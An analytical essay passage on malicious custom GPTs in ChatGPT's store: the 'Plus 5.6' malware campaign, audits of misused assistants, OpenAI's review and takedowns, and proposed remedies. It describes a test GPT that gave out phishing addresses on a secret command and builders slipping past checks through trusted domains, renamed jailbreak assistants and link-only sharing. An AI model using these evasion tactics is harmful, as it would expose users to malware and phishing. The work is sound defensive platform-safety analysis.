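The attackers needed only a custom GPT with instructions to repeat one message. Building one takes no technical skill, although the malware did require expertise. They did not have to exploit any flaw in ChatGPT, according to Clubic's *Une campagne ClickFix détourne les GPT personnalisés de ChatGPT*.

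After OpenAI removed Plus 5.6, Huntress found another custom GPT that spread the same trojan. It is unclear how the attackers obtained it, because OpenAI had already stopped people from creating custom GPTs on personal accounts. They may have used a company workspace, taken over someone else's account or rewritten the instructions of an assistant they already had. If they rewrote an old assistant, its age and past behaviour would have falsely reassured users.

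### Forty incidents, two confirmed through a custom GPT

Huntress responded to at least 40 incidents that stemmed from the Google Sites page and confirmed that two of them "came through a Custom GPT instance" (Help Net Security, *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT*). Some news reports confused the two figures. ETV Bharat, for example, wrote that hackers had used fake custom GPTs to infect at least 40 victims.

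The victims in the other 38 or more incidents may have reached the page some other way, or they may have come through a custom GPT without leaving enough evidence to prove it. Two is therefore the minimum number of incidents that came through custom GPTs, and two out of 40 is a poor estimate of their share.

The attackers also used other routes. Island, another security company, investigated the broader operation for three months and found 26 lookalike ChatGPT destinations, 71 Google advertising campaigns and about 850 visits that began with a paid advertisement. ConsumerAffairs' *Fake ChatGPT scam uses trusted websites to trick users into installing malware* reports that Island cautioned against counting these visits as confirmed infections. Digital Trends' *A fake ChatGPT model on the official website is tricking users* dates the activity to between late May and August, so most of it came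 before Plus 5.6.

Some of the 40 incidents may not have been successful infections, because a security team can stop an attack halfway. Many attacks probably did succeed, since TechRadar reports that the trojan went on to install further components in most of the cases Huntress investigated. The count also covers only computers that Huntress monitors, so it would miss people who looked for ChatGPT on an unprotected home computer, and they may have been the easiest victims.

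Attackers can put a message on OpenAI's website without a custom GPT, so Digital Trends seems optimistic in suggesting that the retirement of custom GPTs in December might make this trick short-lived. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs*, a campaign disclosed in May 2026 used ChatGPT's sharing feature to display a fake notice about heavy traffic. Visitors who believed it went on to a fake download page for an OpenAI app.

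### What each investigation would have missed

GPTracker's domain scan would probably have missed Plus 5.6 because it covered only listings, and the dangerous link appeared in the assistant's replies. The link also led to a page on a Google domain, which security vendors are unlikely to label malicious as a whole. According to eWeek, using trusted domains helped the attackers in the May campaign get past simple reputation checks.

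Plus 5.6 may not have been in the store, because an advertisement can lead to an assistant that its builder shares only by link. Sharing by link has long suited builders who want to stay anonymous, and in January 2024 it was their only option, according to *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (2024).

An auditor could have exposed Plus 5.6 by sending it a single message, but could also have missed it because of timing or data cleaning. The replacement assistant was still online when Help Net Security tried it but no longer pointed to the malicious page, so an audit that day would have found nothing wrong. An automated audit might also have discarded the original's reply because it looked like a notice of technical trouble. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, left out 13 assistants because of server errors. Auditors looking for malicious links should keep replies from conversations that appear to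 have failed and check any addresses in them.

Huntress instead traced suspicious activity on a customer's computer back to its source. This method can show that an assistant led to real harm, but it works poorly for phishing. Someone who types a password into a fake login page may have no malware on their computer for a security company to find. Vendors had labelled 33 of the 50 domains in GPTracker's scan as phishing, so this kind of investigation could easily have missed their victims.

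The scan covered three quarters of a million assistants but did not show that any of them had harmed a user. Huntress confirmed two cases in which a custom GPT led to an attack on a real computer, but those cases can't be used to estimate how many other assistants do the same. The two results can't be combined into an infection rate either, because the scan counted interactions with different assistants two years earlier. Calculating a rate for Plus 5.6 alone would require the number of people who opened it. Google should know how many people clicked the advertisements, and OpenAI should know how many of them typed a message, but the accounts of the campaign include neither figure.

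## How well platform review and removal worked

Auditors can see the assistants that OpenAI let people use but not the ones it rejected, so nobody outside the company can judge how good its review was by counting the violators that got through. Removal is easier to study, because researchers can send OpenAI a list of assistants and check later which ones are still online. Within two weeks, 1,316 assistants disappeared after one such report and seven after another.

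### Two stores with the same violations

Imagine two stores that each have 100,000 published assistants, of which 300 break the rules.

| | Lenient store | Strict store |
|---|---|---|
| Violating assistants submitted | 320 | 3,000 |
| Stopped by review | 20 | 2,700 |
| Published | 300 | 300 |
| Violation rate an auditor finds | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Share of violators stopped | 6% | 90% |

An auditor would get the same result in both stores and might conclude that their reviews were equally good. In fact, the strict store had to deal with nearly ten times as many people trying to break its rules, and it stopped most of them. The calculation needs two numbers:

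share stopped = R ÷ (R + P)

Audits can estimate how many violating assistants pass the platform's review but not how many it rejects, and both numbers are needed to calculate the share it stops. GPTracker found 2,051 assistants that openly advertised a prohibited purpose. If OpenAI had rejected another 500 like them, its review would have stopped 20%. If it had rejected 20,000, the figure would be 91%. OpenAI has not published the number it rejected, and its replies to researchers and reporters, as they relay them, don't include it either.

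Even knowing R would not be enough to judge a store's review process. A store that rejected every submission would stop all the violators, so an auditor also needs to know how many harmless assistants it rejected. If a strict store deters the most blatant violators, only well-disguised ones still submit, and the share stopped can fall even as the store gets safer.

An outsider could measure review directly by submitting assistants that break the rules and counting how many get through. Hou and colleagues submitted one such assistant, TaskMaster, which handed out phishing addresses on a secret command, and it got into the GPT Store. One acceptance doesn't show how often review fails, because even a review that stopped 95% of such assistants would let through one in 20. Submitting fifty would give a usable estimate, but it would also put something harmful within reach of real users, and OpenAI's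 current policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing".

Audits can show that review missed particular assistants that should have been easy to find. The 97 detector-evasion assistants that one account published in four hours were all still online at least 75 days later, when GPTracker began its crawls. A limit on how many near-identical assistants an account can publish within a few hours would have caught them. Either OpenAI had no such limit, or it didn't regard detector evasion as a violation.

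### What happened to 1,804 reported assistants

Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 misused assistants to OpenAI on 11 September 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By their next crawl, on 25 September, 1,316 (73%) were gone, the largest removal of misused assistants in their data. More had disappeared by later crawls, but the researchers give no final count. They write that OpenAI "took down thousands" after the report, which is hard to reconcile with their figures, because they reported 2,051 assistants in all and the only total they give for removals is 1,316.

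Builders may themselves have withdrawn some of the 1,316 assistants, but mass withdrawal is very unlikely. Only 542 of the 2,051 misused assistants came from builders with more than one, so the 1,316 must have come from at least 774 different builders, who had no obvious reason to all withdraw their work in the same fortnight.

The report may not have caused all of the removals. Gizmodo had sent OpenAI its own list of more than 100 apparent violators around the same time. OpenAI also announced an update to its safety and security practices on 16 September, which Shen and colleagues mark on their timeline. Either event might have prompted OpenAI to remove some of these assistants anyway. To separate the effects, researchers could report a randomly chosen half of their list first and compare removals between the two halves after two weeks. This delay would be acceptable for assistants that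 give sports-betting tips, but not for those used for phishing.

OpenAI may have checked each assistant on the list, or it may have deleted them in bulk on the researchers' word. At five minutes per assistant, checking all 1,804 would take about 150 hours, which a small team could manage in two weeks. The removals would independently confirm most of the researchers' judgements only if OpenAI did its own checks.

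According to Shen and colleagues, many of the misused assistants had been active for months before the report. The researchers found them using one of OpenAI's own cheap models and two human readers, so OpenAI could have run the same search. Once OpenAI had the list, it apparently acted quickly on about three quarters of it. OpenAI therefore seems to have been worse at finding openly advertised violations than at removing them.

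The researchers reported the remaining 247 on 12 November 2024, two days before they submitted the paper, so the outcome is missing.

### Builders who started again

Five builders published a new misused assistant after one of their earlier ones had disappeared. One of them created "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" on 31 May 2024. It was still there on 17 July but gone by the 31 July crawl. On 3 August, the same builder published another assistant called "Vortex GPT".

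Shen and colleagues attribute the disappearance to OpenAI. The new name supports this, since the builder seems to have thought that "JAILBROKEN" had attracted attention. If they are right, OpenAI removed the assistant but let the account keep publishing, which would be consistent with its stated policy of banning accounts only for egregious behaviour.

Five is probably an undercount. The researchers compared assistants from the same builder account, so they would have missed any builder who returned under a new account. They also had only about four weeks of data after the large removal in September, and some builders may have taken longer than that to notice the removal or replace their assistant.

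### Seven disappearances after an email

Rodriguez and colleagues had a very different experience when they emailed OpenAI with documentation of the violations and example conversations. Five days later OpenAI replied, expressed interest and directed them to a public form that they would have to complete for each assistant. The researchers considered this unfeasible. At three minutes per form, reporting all 459 assistants that had failed their test would have taken about 23 hours, which is tedious but possible, though OpenAI could have accepted a spreadsheet instead.

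Over the following two weeks, seven of the reported assistants disappeared from the store. They included assistants for giving teenagers sexual guidance, simulating a romantic partner, cheating on academic work, generating research articles and hacking illegally.

The paper does not give the number of assistants in the email, so the removal rate is unknown. The seven that disappeared would be 1.5% of those reported if the researchers reported all 459, or 35% if they documented only 20 as examples.

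Builders may also have removed the assistants themselves, and with so few cases this is a serious alternative explanation. Some assistants leave the store every fortnight without being reported. Rodriguez and colleagues could have estimated how many by checking whether the 323 assistants that passed their test were still there after two weeks, but they report no such check. If five of those had also gone, the seven disappearances would be no evidence that OpenAI acted on the email.

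### "Plus 5.6" removed and replaced

Huntress reported the malicious assistant "Plus 5.6" to OpenAI, which removed it on 25 September 2026, according to ETV Bharat. Two days later, Huntress found another assistant from the same campaign. It had the same name, as SC Media notes, so even a check for reused names should have caught it.

The accounts of the campaign do not include the date of Huntress's report, so OpenAI's response time is unknown. The attackers may have had the replacement ready before the original came down, so the two days are not a measure of how fast they rebuilt.

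It is also unclear whether the replacement was removed. SC Media wrote that both assistants appeared to be down by the afternoon of Tuesday 29 September. Help Net Security found the replacement still online, but it no longer sent users to the malicious page. The two outlets may have checked at different times. If the assistant stayed up with a harmless message, the attackers may have edited it, or OpenAI may have disabled the link. Huntress's researchers believed the attackers were already preparing another installer.

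Other companies that host users' content face the same problem. Huntress' *Inside FakeAgent* (2026) describes a malware campaign that used an Artifact, a published page made with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Huntress reported the page to Anthropic, and it was gone by 22 July, within about a day of the activity Huntress was investigating. According to the security company Trend Micro, Anthropic disabled the shared Claude conversations used in a separate campaign and banned the accounts responsible. The reports on "Plus 5.6" do not mention a ban. OpenAI may well have imposed one, in which case the attackers had another account.

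### Why the results differed so much

| Report | Assistants reported | What the evidence consisted of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, September 2024 | 1,804 | Public listings | 1,316 gone within two weeks |
| Gizmodo, September 2024 | More than 100 | Public listings | Pornography, deepfake and betting assistants gone, many cheating and medical ones still there |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Not stated | Conversations | Seven gone after two weeks |
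| Huntress, September 2026 | One, then a replacement | Malware on customers' computers | Original removed, replacement removed or harmless |

The kind of violation clearly mattered. Gizmodo sent OpenAI a single list, and some types of assistant disappeared while others stayed, so the way it reported them cannot explain the difference. OpenAI seems to have been readier to act against pornography than against cheating. GPTracker's results do not contradict this. The researchers don't break down the removals by scenario, and the totals would fit even if OpenAI had left every assistant in their Fraud category online. (At least 297 of the 544 must have been in the first report, which leaves up to 1,507 others, more than enough for the 1,316 that disappeared.)

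OpenAI may also have found the evidence from listings easier to act on. An employee can read a name and a few conversation starters in seconds, but to confirm a bad answer they have to open the assistant and ask again, and the answer may be different. If plain ChatGPT would also give the same bad answer, as it did for most of the questions in that audit, removing the assistant looks rather arbitrary.

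Some rules were clearer than others. OpenAI's usage policy has never defined academic dishonesty, but it is clear without a definition that an assistant should not install spyware. OpenAI also explicitly banned virtual girlfriends at the time, and many of those in the Madrid team's sample were recognisable from their names. If the email listed dozens of them and only a few disappeared, OpenAI's handling of the report is a better explanation than doubt about the rule.

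That makes the reporting channel important. OpenAI was able to process a list of 1,804 assistants in 2024, yet it told the Madrid researchers, who had at most 459, to submit them one at a time. The reports may have reached different departments. Shen and colleagues do not describe how they submitted their list, so it is unclear whether a better address would have helped the Madrid team. Most likely, the Madrid team had less success both because its cases were more debatable than the obvious violations on Shen and colleagues' list and because it used a channel that didn't work.

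### Remedies and how much they would have caught

Shen and colleagues recommend that store owners scan listings with a language model, check the websites linked to assistants, test suspicious assistants regularly, track builders' reputations and publish safety reports. Rodriguez and colleagues focus on automated testing, which they say would also spare human moderators repeated exposure to disturbing material. The audits contain enough data to estimate roughly what some of these measures would achieve.

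Scanning listings has the best evidence. GPTracker's scan flagged 3,166 assistants across the store, which people could check in about 264 hours at five minutes each. Human checks would be essential, since human readers rejected about a third of the candidates. Builders would also learn to avoid the scan. The owner of Vortex GPT removed one word from its name, and a more careful builder could make the whole listing sound innocent.

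Testing assistants by conversation would find some rule-breaking ones that a listing scan misses, but in a store this large even a small error rate would produce many false alarms. Shen and colleagues suggest asking the original model the same forbidden questions and looking for assistants that behave worse. In the Madrid team's comparison with GPT-4, 382 assistants failed, but only 34 of them failed where GPT-4 passed. This method would give the store owner a much shorter list to review, but it would leave out the other 348 because GPT-4 failed too, including any virtual girlfriends among them.

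The timing of tests also matters. Huntress's researchers told Help Net Security that campaigns like "Plus 5.6" often stay online for only hours or days. A test every two weeks, the interval between GPTracker's crawls, would have a one-in-seven chance of catching an assistant that was malicious for two days. Testing at publication and after every edit would be far more effective, because a builder has to save a change to the instructions before it affects users. Testing after edits will still matter until the retirement, because OpenAI lets builders edit existing custom GPTs unless they have migrated them to plugins, which makes the original read-only.

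Domain scanning takes little effort, and GPTracker's scan identified 446 assistants whose builder's name led to a malicious website. OpenAI would have to follow redirects, as the researchers did, and repeat the scan, since a site can become malicious after the assistant is published. The scan should also cover links in the assistants' answers, which OpenAI can see across the whole store. Even then, the scan would probably have missed "Plus 5.6", whose link led to a trusted Google domain.

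A reputation system would have done little about openly advertised misuse, because 92% of the builders responsible had made only one such assistant. If OpenAI had blocked every builder after their first violation, the 125 repeat builders would have published 125 misused assistants instead of 542, and the total would have fallen by 20%. That estimate is optimistic, because one builder made 97 of these assistants and probably published them all before any review could have damaged the account's reputation. Excluding that builder's assistants, the reduction would be about 16%.

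The same calculation gives a very different result for malicious websites, where 25 builders were responsible for 421 of the 446 assistants. Blocking each of these builders after their first assistant would have prevented up to 396, or 89% of the total. A reputation system would therefore be most useful against builders who publish many assistants to promote the same site. To get around it, they would have to keep opening new accounts.

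Safety reports would not stop violations by themselves, but they are the only remedy on the list that could show how good the review is. A useful report would include how many violating assistants OpenAI rejected before publication, how many it removed afterwards and how long those had been online. It should also give the number of successful appeals, as a sign of how often OpenAI blocked harmless assistants. Outsiders would need to check a sample of the decisions, because OpenAI would be counting violations by its own interpretation of the rules. The total number of removals alone would be nearly useless, because a high figure could mean either that moderation was vigilant or that the initial review had let too much through.

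### Review in the plugin directory

Builders who want to replace a public GPT with a publicly listed plugin must go through a more formal process. They upload the plugin as a ZIP file, fix any problems that the automated checks find, and submit it for review. Once OpenAI approves it, they choose when to publish, according to OpenAI's developer introduction to the plugin directory. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* apply to every plugin in the directory, including those with only "skills", the written instructions that tell ChatGPT how to do a task. For custom GPTs, OpenAI promised only that an assistant "may be checked automatically" before it went public.

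OpenAI also requires builders to verify their identity under the name they plan to publish with, which should make it harder to return under a new name after a removal. But this would not necessarily keep out malicious builders. The 50 builders with malicious websites in GPTracker's data had all proved that they owned those sites.

Changes to a plugin's skills or public description require a new ZIP file. But if a plugin connects to an outside service through an MCP server, OpenAI picks up changes to the server automatically, and "eligible updates" go live after automated checks.

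If the builder of Campus Companion, the invented study assistant, wanted to add an instruction to write whole essays, they would have to upload a new package, which would presumably go through review again. If they wanted the grammar service to start asking for students' home addresses, they could change the server, and the automated checks would have to detect it. If the service began selling the essays it already received, the plugin would not need to change, so no check of the plugin could detect the sales.

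A builder can also avoid the directory by sending people the ZIP file, which they load into ChatGPT themselves. OpenAI's notice, as reported by enlinea.pe, mentions review only for the directory. Loading a file takes more effort than clicking on an advertisement, which should deter some victims. But the people who fell for "Plus 5.6" copied a command and ran it on their own computers, so the extra effort is unlikely to stop everyone.

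No one outside OpenAI appears to have published an audit of the plugin directory yet. Auditors could start by looking for plugin versions of the assistants that earlier studies reported. Finding one would show that the new review had let through a known violation. If one was missing, OpenAI might have rejected it, or its builder might never have submitted it.
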